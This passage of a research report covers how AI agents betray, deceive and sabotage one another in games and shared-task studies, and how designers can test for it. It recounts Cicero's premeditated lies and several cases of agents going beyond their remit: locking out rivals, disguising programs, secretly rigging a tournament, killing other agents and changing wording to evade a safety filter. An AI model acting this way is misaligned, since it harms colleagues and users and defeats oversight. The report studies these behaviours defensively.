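The second term favoured moves that a human player would probably make after such a conversation, which usually included the promised ones, but its weight was very small. If a promised move was a hundred times as likely as a betrayal, the term favoured the promise by only 0.014, on a scale where a win counts as 1. A betrayal that raised Cicero's chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points was enough to outweigh it. Another filter blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as those revealing a planned attack to its victim.

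Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Another member of the project said Cicero would never intentionally backstab. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy professional who worked with Meta, told Vice that Cicero "performs better when it doesn't lie" (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*).

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) report several cases from the game records that contradict this description. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend them if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another, Cicero broke a non-aggression pact with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

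Park and colleagues call the North Sea case premeditated because Cicero planned the attack before making its promise to England, so a later change of mind cannot explain the broken promise. One possible explanation is that Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current turn, while a model that imitated human players supplied the moves for later turns. Cicero's promises about the future could therefore sound sincere without any connection to what it would do, though the effect on England was the same as that of a deliberate lie.

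The cases show that Cicero betrayed allies, but not how often. Meta did not dispute the deceptions when Agence France-Presse asked about them. It replied that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the research in its products (Taipei Times, 2024).

### How much Cicero's success depended on cooperation

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later measured how often Cicero broke its word and whether it needed allies at all. In 24 games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some of their opponents were AI. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the games, but Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 if everyone had played equally well. Cicero also held more centres on average than humans did with each of the seven powers.

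To detect broken promises, the researchers used a program to compare the moves that players agreed to in their messages with the moves they made. The program flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. Only about half of the flags were correct, so the exact rates are unreliable. The program also missed broken promises that did not mention a particular move, such as a general promise of alliance. Still, the results give no sign that Cicero was less reliable than the people it played.

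However, people judged 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero to be lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. They also marked 5.3% of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of those to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it did not hold grudges. This fits the experiments with sanctioning agents, in which agents that did not punish betrayal suffered more from it.

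Cicero was also less persuasive than the human players. Human players changed plans and made a suggested move 21.1% of the time when another human suggested it, and 10.9% of the time when Cicero did.

The researchers then tested whether Cicero needed conversation to win. In each of 180 games between copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Of those that could, some wrote ordinary messages, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Meaningful messages brought at most 0.2 more centres than random ones, which is well within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more centres.

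Cicero's strength therefore came mostly from its choice of moves. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (USC Viterbi, 2024) that Cicero had been trained on a great deal of Diplomacy and could choose good moves. Conversation may still have helped it against people, who respond to messages differently from the copies of Cicero in those games. But its wins are weak evidence either that it had learned to cooperate or that it won through deceit.

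### Language models that play Diplomacy

General language models can now play the full game without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a program that describes the board to a model in words, passes messages between players and collects their orders. They tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight games. A model could break a promise by attacking, helping someone else attack or failing to do what it had promised. Another language model, GPT-4o, identified the promises and judged whether the next orders kept them.

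The table shows the percentage of promises each model broke. The totals for Qwen3 and Mistral Small are calculated from how often they made each kind of promise.

| Model | Stay neutral | Defend or not attack | Join an attack | Support a unit | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
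| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

Duffy and colleagues call these betrayal rates and suggest that models break the promises that would limit their freedom most. Incompetence may explain much of the pattern. The models had difficulty writing support orders correctly, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of all orders in the main benchmark. In one test, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time, and a model that does nothing breaks every promise to attack, even if it didn't intend to betray anyone.

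The model may also have broken some promises because it forgot them. It would not see the full conversation when it chose its orders, so the program prompted it to summarise its agreements after each negotiation. A promise missing from the summary could easily go unkept.

Promises to stay neutral are a better measure of betrayal, because a model usually has to act to break one. Kimi-K2 broke these almost three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made more promises to attack, but that explains little of the overall gap between the two models. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%. The ranking of the models in between is uncertain, because each played only eight games and GPT-4o's judgements were only moderately consistent when the researchers repeated them at different settings.

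Two games suggest that Kimi-K2's conduct depended on its opponent. Against a weaker model playing Italy, it threatened war unless Italy withdrew its armies. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 later invaded. Against OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. o3 then took more of its territory and eliminated it. Kimi-K2 passed on information about another player as a parting gift. These are single cases, but they are a reason to test an agent with both weaker and stronger partners.

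Alliances may also have restrained o3. It scored about the same as Kimi-K2 when the models could negotiate, but did clearly better without negotiation. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, but they did not track whether it kept its promises.

### What the instructions changed

The instructions in these games told each model to pursue world domination, expand aggressively and control 18 supply centres, adding, "Nothing else will do." That sentence ruled out a shared draw, which would have given allies a reason to stay together. The program also asked each model to note which agreed moves it intended to carry out. This made the model's plans easier to track, but reminded it that it could break its word.

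The researchers also tried more aggressive instructions. In the strongest version, they told models that staying still meant a 0% chance of winning and that their units were conquistadors. Mistral Small then left its units in place 24.1% of the time, down from 58.9%. Another small model, Devstral Small, won nine games out of ten, up from three.

Nobody counted broken promises in this experiment, so it does not show whether the instructions increased betrayal. They could have increased it, because a model that moves more has more chances to attack an ally, or reduced it, because such a model is less likely to break a promise through inaction. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that instructions can turn a language model from a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one without retraining. A test of betrayal should therefore compare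 neutral, aggressive and cooperative instructions, and count attacks on allies separately from failures to help.

In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral Small, and varied the method it had to use. Lies made a player less hostile 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command did so 31% of the time. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had little effect. An agent that any partner can win over this way endangers its real allies, even if it never plans to betray them.

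The four models whose promises the researchers tracked date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's, so their rates are a poor guide to how models would behave now. Vending-Bench Arena has newer examples of broken alliances, including GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent betrayal, but no rate comparable with those in Diplomacy. Hidden-role games test something different, because their teams are fixed but secret.

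### Is it the model or the scoring?

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 had the same aim and the same instructions but broke promises to stay neutral at very different rates. This is some evidence that a model's betrayal rate reflects its character, but skill could explain part of the difference, because a stronger player sees more opportunities to gain by attacking.

But the game causes much of the betrayal. The learned deviator kept nearly all of its agreements because the other players punished betrayal, though it still aimed to win. Human players also broke promises to each other in Diplomacy, though they do not usually attack their colleagues at work. An article in The Conversation, *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, argues that a game of world domination was probably a poor choice for testing whether AI can learn to collaborate with people.

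A better test of the scoring's influence is to keep the same model and change how it earns points. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) does this with a version of the game that has no winner. After each year, a player earns one point for every supply centre it holds and loses one for every military unit it keeps. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible over a fixed number of years.

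A player with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, but one with five centres and one unit earns four points. Everyone can therefore do well by disarming together. One player's success no longer has to come at another's expense, although players do not share their points.

Mukobi and colleagues had language models play both versions and counted how often one player took a centre from another. The models did this much less in Welfare Diplomacy, where they no longer needed to defeat everyone else. The instructions also described a different goal in each version, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the stated goal. In Welfare Diplomacy, GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, reached the highest joint welfare of the models tested. They multiplied the players' scores to measure joint welfare, so that one player's large gain could not hide another's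 failure.

The new scoring also changes when betrayal is worthwhile. Suppose a player spends 2 points on keeping two units for a year and uses them to take three undefended centres. If it then disbands the units and nobody retaliates, it earns 3 extra points each year. An attack in the final year gains only 1 point, while one with five years of scoring left gains 13. Early attacks gain more but leave more time for punishment. In standard Diplomacy, by contrast, a late attack can win the game. Rewarding partners at each stage of a job, instead of giving one large prize at the end, therefore makes last-minute betrayal less attractive.

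In a simplified version of the game with at least six players, the researchers proved that disarming can be stable if the other players join forces to punish anyone who attacks. Everyone earns more by disarming earlier, but they then have to be ready to punish attackers for longer. The proof fails if players disarm two years before the end, because an attacker may then capture enough undefended centres to profit before the others can respond.

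The language models disarmed but did not punish. Mukobi and colleagues tested this by adding one or two exploiters that cooperated at first. Once the others had reduced their forces, or after three game years, the exploiters switched to a policy trained to win standard Diplomacy and seized undefended centres. Near the end, they disarmed again to collect points. Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense.

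The victims kept assuming that the exploiters were peaceful long after the attacks began, and failed to defend themselves or plan a joint response. Their peaceful play had depended on everyone else being peaceful too. A low betrayal rate among cooperative agents is therefore no evidence that they can cope with a member that attacks. A designer has to add such a member to find out.

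## Teams of language models: conflicting orders, withheld help and private goals

The language models in the Diplomacy experiments had not trained together, and each got its goal from its instructions. The same is true of most language-model agents that now work together. According to Anderson, public information shows the leading laboratories training models to work with other agents in only one way, by having them practice as subagents.

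The designer of a team of language models usually can't set a sharing weight or penalise a harmful act during training. They can write "work together" in the instructions, but ignoring those instructions doesn't change an agent's network. Instructions, context and general training take the place of a shared reward, and the closest thing an agent has to an individual reward is success at its own task.

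### Three incompatible orders

In its conflict study, published in August 2026, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same software, one in Go, one in Rust and one in TypeScript. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the software ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach. The agents had four hours in each run, and the researchers ran the test 120 times with each model. They had seen similar behaviour in real use.

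When an agent installed its own version, it replaced someone else's, and all the models soon turned to sabotage. Agents locked accounts, stopped programs, and disguised their own programs as a rival's or as routine system software. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent noted that shutting the others out might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against the prospect of an endless cycle of reinstallation.

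Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, taking away the others' access, and in others all but one gave up. Some runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settled the matter another way. The rest were unsettled when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or were among the dozens that never settled. Anthropic attributes this to the older models' repeated failure to consider what the other agents wanted. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

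These results cover only how the runs ended, so they don't show that more capable models avoid conflict. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving anything, and in some runs they later reversed the lockout and made a truce. Such a run counts as a truce even though two agents lost their access, and that damage matters as much to a designer as the truce does. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out a task is separate from willingness to cooperate, and that a more skilful model can use force sooner.

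Agents that agree to a truce can also settle a question that was not theirs to decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let the others notice. The other two lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' orders. In other successful runs, the agents cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. This was the better outcome because only a person could say which language the software should use.

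Mythos 5 was less peaceful in a similar conflict that nobody had planned. Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a software fault that sometimes started several agents working on maths problems in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on how often they could call the model. Many killed the other agents in their folder and used disguised names and decoy programs to try to avoid being killed themselves. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down, so they changed their vocabulary.

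The maths problems did not require one agent to fail for another to succeed. The agents fought over files and capacity that a better set-up would have kept separate for each agent. Anderson expects more such conflicts as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, because small mistakes in a set-up could then start one, even in a team that is supposed to cooperate.

### Whether an agent can defect from a team it doesn't know about

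The designer's aim defines a team, so three agents that a company assigns to work on its software are a team even if none of them has any information about the others. If one agent locks out the other two, it completes its own task but leaves the company with less than it wanted, which is defection when judged by its effects.

"Conflicting orders" describes the cause of the harm in this experiment better than "defection" does, for two reasons. The researchers set tasks that could not all succeed, so there was no good joint result to spoil. An agent that mistakes its colleagues for attackers may also believe that it is defending its owner's system. These agents needed information first, whereas the word "defection" suggests changing what agents gain from harm.

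Ignorance does not excuse everything the agents did, though. An employee who found a stranger's changes on a company server would normally ask about them before locking anyone's account. Several agents did leave messages and ask for help, so the others could have too.

### Withheld help that would have cost nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents still fail to help each other when they know they are on a team and help is free. They used groups of ten agents running on the same model, and instructed every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue and to cooperate.

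Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of the hundred pieces of information scattered among the group. On its turn, an agent could ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it liked and at no cost. A public directory showed who held which pieces, and an agent that sent a piece also kept it. Only the agent that submitted a task earned the $10,000 for it, so sending a piece did not change the sender's revenue.

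A simple program that asked for everything it needed, answered every request and submitted at once completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The researchers compared five runs of each model with that figure. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks, so a poor result suggested unwillingness. When the program answered all the requests, agents only had to ask and submit, so a poor result suggested inability.

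| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests readily but was bad at making them. o3 was good at making requests but did not answer them readily. It did almost perfectly when the program answered for its teammates, and very badly when it had to rely on other copies of itself. In its private notes, 39% of entries mentioned withholding information, putting its own tasks first or using information as leverage, which supports the charge that it was unwilling to help. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no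 market. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

The evidence against o3-mini is weaker, although Yadav and colleagues place it in the same group. In normal play it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained language suggesting that it was withholding help. Its result fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests, but unwillingness would not explain why it did worse when its teammates asked more reliably. o3-mini also stopped submitting many tasks for which it already had all the information, so the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. If so, the test does not separate unwillingness from inability as clearly as it was meant to.

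Withholding did not raise an agent's own revenue, so none of this was strictly defection. It could still have seemed worthwhile to an agent that hoped to trade or wanted to finish ahead of its teammates. The program showed everyone a board with each agent's revenue, which may have encouraged agents to try to finish ahead.

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes. In the first, they added explicit steps to the instructions, telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. In the second, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece. In the third, they hid the revenue board, public messages and the agent's own earlier notes.

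| Model | Normal play | Explicit steps | Bonus for sending | Less visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

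Instructions with explicit steps were the safest choice because they raised every model's average, and they were the most effective change for five of the eight. The researchers suggest that instructions help models that lack ability, while bonuses help models that lack willingness. That fits o3, which gained most from the bonus, but not GPT-5-mini, which they also count as unwilling but which gained more from the instructions.

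The models only read about the bonus and were not trained on it, as they would be with a reward in reinforcement learning. The bonus probably also counted towards the group's revenue, so even an agent that cared only about the group had a new reason to send things. o3's improvement therefore doesn't prove that it had been selfish. A bonus can also pay agents for useless messages, but this program prevented that by ignoring duplicates.

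A public ranking of general capability did not predict the eight models' results. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, positive or negative, and all of them are now well behind the best. But a stronger model can be a worse teammate than a weaker one from the same developer, as o3 was compared with o3-mini.

Newer models still fail to share what they know, though not always on purpose. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents discussed a choice such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which favoured the right option when pooled. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. People in groups make the same mistake when they keep a fact to themselves,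 or mention it once and drop it because the others seem to agree.

### One player with a private aim

An agent can also have an aim that its teammates don't know about, perhaps because a different user gave it instructions. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Werewolf, a game in which two secret werewolves try to outnumber a village of six. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim, a villager called the Seer learns one player's role, and another called the Doctor protects one player from attack. By day, everyone talks and votes on whom to expel.

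The researchers told one player to care only about its own survival and left everyone else's aim unchanged. They tested four models, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and aim. The village won about 71% of ordinary games.

When one villager, Seer or Doctor was selfish, the village's win rate fell by 13.75 percentage points on average and by 37 at most. Fauchard and colleagues print these figures as percentages, but they must be percentage points. With a selfish Doctor, the win rate of the village played by Llama 3.3 fell from 67% to 40%, a drop of 27 points. As a relative fall, that is 40%, which would exceed the stated maximum. The average fall is roughly a fifth of the village's usual wins.

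A selfish Doctor did the most damage with every model because its teammates needed its protection. It protected itself on 38% of nights when running on Qwen 3.5, up from 6%, and on 70% when running on Gemma 4, up from 15%. Selfish Seers revealed their role or what they had learned in 37% of their remarks, down from 53%.

Of the twelve combinations of model and village role, only Qwen's selfish Doctor made a statistically significant difference on its own. With twelve comparisons, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The average fall is more convincing, because it is nearly three times its standard error even if the researchers reused the same 30 ordinary games for all of a model's roles.

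The selfish players hurt their team without significantly improving their own survival. Keeping quiet makes a player look like a werewolf, but speaking up attracts attention. A designer can't count on agents to give up selfish behaviour that doesn't work, since an agent that isn't learning from the results will carry on as before.

Players told to make their own side lose did far more harm. When the Seer had this instruction, the village's win rate fell by as much as 57 points. Although this was sabotage on instruction, it again shows that the harm depends heavily on which member has the private aim. Checking instructions matters most for the agent with the most trusted information or the scarcest resource.

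### Public goods and large groups

A public-goods game is a simple model of free-riding. Each player can keep a unit of money or pay it into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally among all players. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and others, which found that models trained to reason at length free-ride more in such games.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as groups grow. In its version of the game, the pot doubles. In a group of four, a player who pays in 1 gets 0.5 back, so keeping the money gains the player 0.5 and costs the others a total of 1.5. In a group of 64, a player who pays in 1 gets back only about 0.03, so keeping the money gains the player about 0.97 and costs the others a total of about 1.97.

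The researchers asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that favoured the group and half for one that favoured the individual player. Because the strategies were programs, groups of up to 256 players took little compute to run, and people could read a strategy before using it.

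These prompts produced different strategies in different models. Across all possible courses of a short four-player game, Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies contributed about two thirds of the time, while Gemini's did so 39% of the time. Gemini's selfish strategies still did well when they played one another, but GPT's earned close to the lowest possible total. With Claude and GPT, the group's earnings collapsed once the share of group-minded strategies dropped to about 40%.

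Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and the kind of prompt that had earned other users more. They did this for the public-goods game, a game in which at least half the group has to contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game in which players harvest a shared resource that regrows. The table shows where the populations ended up, with joint earnings on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

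| Game | Group-minded prompts, groups of 4 | Joint earnings, groups of 4 | Group-minded prompts, groups of 64 | Joint earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups probably protect cooperation because some happen to consist entirely of cooperators, and those groups earn enough for others to copy them. If 40% of users are group-minded, about 1 in 39 groups of four has only group-minded members. In groups of 64, this practically never happens.

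The simulated agents belonged to separate users, so they were not a team. But a designer applies the same selection to a team by keeping only the instructions of the member that earned the most. Designers should instead choose instructions by how well the whole team does.

Asking agents to cooperate does not always make them do so. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's group-minded strategies reached just 50% of the scale. In a related test by Anthropic, agents with no way to coordinate managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. Each checked for an opening up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

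### How models treat copies of themselves

In many teams, all the agents run on the same model, which might help them cooperate. An agent that expects its partner to reason exactly as it does can argue that they will either both cooperate or both defect, so cooperating is better. Philosophers dispute this argument because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without that information, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of them went from never cooperating to always cooperating, reaching that point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all above that.

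The two aircraft from the first example show how the argument works. Each earns 3 if both wait and 1 if both shoot. If only one shoots, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose an aircraft believes that its partner will copy its choice with probability b and will otherwise shoot. Waiting then earns 3b on average and shooting earns 1, so waiting is better when b is above one third. If the aircraft instead believes that its partner will do the opposite whenever it doesn't copy, shooting could earn 5, and waiting is better only when b is above five sevenths. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was more common.

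The models' reasoning nearly always referred to their own gain and seldom to the good of both players, so their behaviour is not favouritism. They are also easy to mislead about similarity. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were random numbers, and models that read another model's reasoning themselves tended to rate it as very similar to their own. An outsider could exploit such a team by claiming to be a copy of one of its members.

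The argument also weakens as teams grow, and the researchers found cooperation much harder to achieve with more than two players. If an agent is 90% sure that each teammate will choose as it does, and treats their choices as independent, the chance that all of them will is 66% on a team of five and 0.02% on a team of 81.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the same model. They told each agent that the others were copies, asked it to maximise its own reward, and let it make one move without exchanging messages. They scored the joint result against a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A score of 0 meant the equilibrium result, 1 the best possible result and −1 the worst.

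In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored nearly as high in some but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game. Smaller models often did badly when the best result required the two players to choose differently. Identical agents with the same information tend to make the same choice, which prevents that result.

In games between teams of two or three agents, most of the models scored below the equilibrium when they had three actions to choose from. Their public-goods scores were about −0.25. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost, so we don't know whether those models would have reached the equilibrium score. They also did not report how the same models play when they know nothing about their partner, so it is hard to say how much knowing about the partner helped.

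### What a designer can do

The first priority is to give the agents compatible tasks, because three agents can't put one program into three languages, however well they cooperate. Someone should read all the instructions side by side before the agents start and check whether every task could succeed at once. Dividing the work also helps. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made many conflicting changes and left them unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still merged its work. Giving the agents set roles, or putting one in charge, made little difference.

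Agents should also know who their teammates are and what each is doing. In the conflict study's runs that ended well, agents had often worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. This suggests that knowing about teammates helps, but Anthropic did not compare agents that knew about each other from the start with agents that didn't. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, the agents knew their teammates and their common goal, but several models still did badly. Telling them what to do when a teammate asks for something helped. This takes one sentence and should be in any team's instructions.

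A record of past conduct may help agents decide which teammates to trust. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents play repeated games of Avalon, a hidden-role game, and remember earlier ones. In the second part of a 50-game series, the two players with the best reputations went on about 46% more missions than the two with the worst. But agents that reasoned for longer let early missions succeed before sabotaging a later one in 75% of games, compared with 36% for agents that reasoned briefly. A good record is therefore a weak reason to trust an agent with something much more valuable than it has handled before.

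Warning agents that a teammate may have a private aim had little effect in Werewolf. Fauchard and colleagues asked the players twice a day whether anyone was secretly pursuing a different goal, and more than 90% of the answers were no. They also cite earlier work in which safety warnings reduced the effect of attacks but made agents less willing to work together.

Separate permissions limit the damage when instructions fail. The agents in the conflict study could lock each other out only because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. Security specialists in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* recommend giving every agent its own identity, the fewest rights its task requires, and no power to disable another agent. Most of them work for security companies and none reports testing this advice, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent without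 that power can't stop a teammate's program, whatever it believes about the teammate. The accident with the maths problems suggests also giving each agent its own folder and its own share of any limited capacity. Permissions don't stop agents from withholding help, and tighter ones can worsen the problem by making agents depend more on each other's answers.

Finally, agents need a way to reach a person and an instruction to use it. Some of the agents in Anthropic's study asked for a person without prompting, while others escalated, gave up or held a tournament. The instructions should therefore specify when an agent must stop, such as when it finds that somebody has undone its work or when it is about to remove a teammate's access. The software should enforce the pause, because a person may not read the agent's message until an hour later, when one agent may already have locked out the other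 two.

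## Testing a team for defection before it is used

Compatible tasks, limited permissions and a way to reach a person make agents less likely to harm one another, but a designer has to run the whole team to find out whether these measures are enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that agents that pass safety tests individually can still fail as a team. Their August report for the Australian government recommends assembling the complete team in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no real damage. The test should start with few agents and few permitted actions, then become more realistic.

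A test for defection must also establish why harm happened, because accidents, defection, free-riding and conflicting orders can look the same in a log.

### Log who harmed whom

The log should record every time one agent damages or blocks another, or fails to give requested help. Each entry should include the time, which agents were involved and what each could observe. For language-model agents, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping all messages, each recipient's interpretation of them, and all intermediate results, so that investigators can find where a misunderstanding began.

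The game by Hawili and colleagues can record 11,192 values each time it is played, and 81% of them identify who did what to whom. While setting the rewards, the researchers found from these records that healers spent most of their healing on allies at full health. A simple total of healing would have counted this as help, so the log should also record whether help was useful.

### Replay the harm with a different action

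The designer can measure what an act changed by replaying the moment with a harmless default action instead, which is the same comparison used in a difference reward. The actor's gain is its score with the act minus its score with the default. The victim's loss and the team's loss are each the result with the default minus the result with the act.

When an agent harms a teammate, the act may be defection if the agent gained and the team lost. If the agent gained nothing, it more likely made a mistake. If the team's result improved, the act was a sacrifice that the team's scoring rewards.

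One replay is seldom enough, because chance also affects the result. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, each version needs about 130 runs for a 1-point difference to be twice its standard error. A simulator that can repeat a game exactly reduces the number of runs needed. Hawili and colleagues replayed all 7,200 games of a tournament, and each replay matched the original.

As in the earlier credit example, the result depends on the default, which should be a harmless action that a competent agent would take in that position.

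An agent can gain from shooting a teammate by accident, so the designer should replay the situation without the gain, for example by removing the enemy behind the teammate. If the agent still fires, it probably isn't firing for the gain.

### Change the reward

Next, the designer retrains the agents with full team reward. If the harm disappears, it was probably defection; otherwise, it is more likely an accident or a lack of skill. With language-model agents, the designer can instead rerun the same situations, changing only the sentence that states each agent's aim.

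Retraining a network can change its behaviour even when the reward stays the same. The designer should therefore train several new teams with the old reward and several with the team reward. Harm can also disappear because the new agents do less, for example by hiding in a corner and never shooting. Counting friendly hits per shot fired near a teammate, as well as per episode, helps to reveal this.

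### Make betrayal pay

Ordinary episodes may offer few chances to gain by harming a teammate, so the designer has to create some. The break-even harm ratio predicts what a reward-maximising agent will do in them. For a team of five with a sharing weight of 0.8, the ratio is 2.25. If the designer sets up situations in which the teammate would lose 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 points for each point the agent gains, a reward-maximising agent will do harm only in the first two. An agent that does harm in all four probably can't see or avoid the harm, and one that does none may not have discovered the opportunity.

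Some test situations should come near the end of a job, when teammates can no longer retaliate, and some should involve harm that is hard to trace. Reid and colleagues also recommend introducing faults, such as an unavailable agent, a late reply or contradictory results from two tools. These faults could lead to defection because an agent may mistake a teammate's delay for sabotage and retaliate.

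How often agents will do harm in use depends on how often these situations arise, as well as on how agents behave in them. Every run of Anthropic's conflict study began with incompatible orders, so the study shows how models behave in such a conflict but not how often one arises. For example, if one job in 50 tempts agents to defect and they do so in 10% of those jobs, they defect in 0.2% of all jobs.

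The designer should keep these results out of training. Reid and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to evade it.

### Swap in unfamiliar teammates

Hawili and colleagues took the five-agent team that won their tournament and replaced one member at a time with an agent trained by a different method. The team did worse with 24 of the 25 replacements, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, in a game where 20 points wins. Four of the replacements made the team lose more often than it won.

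Teams did worst with strangers that stood farther from their teammates, partly because healing and protection reach only nearby agents. The other four members barely changed their positions to suit the newcomer. None of this was friendly fire, so a drop in performance after a swap shows that the team depends on familiar partners, and the designer still needs the log and replays to find out whether anyone defected.

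Testing a mixed team can also reveal exploitation that doesn't appear in a team of copies. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language models in new versions of the river-cleaning and apple-harvesting games, where agents also had to discover hidden rules. They put five different models in one group and told each that only its own score counted. In the river game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Opus earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that did the least cleaning gained the most.

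In the harvesting game, Opus had left some apples on the trees so that more would grow when it played with copies of itself. When it played with the other models, it noted that apples it left "mostly go to others", and it stopped waiting for them to grow back.

### What to report beside the win rate

The mixed group in the river game collected more apples than any group of copies except the Opus 5.5 group. One member did most of the cleaning and others exploited it, but the group was a good team if judged only by its total. Win rates leave out even more, such as how many aircraft survived in the air combat study.

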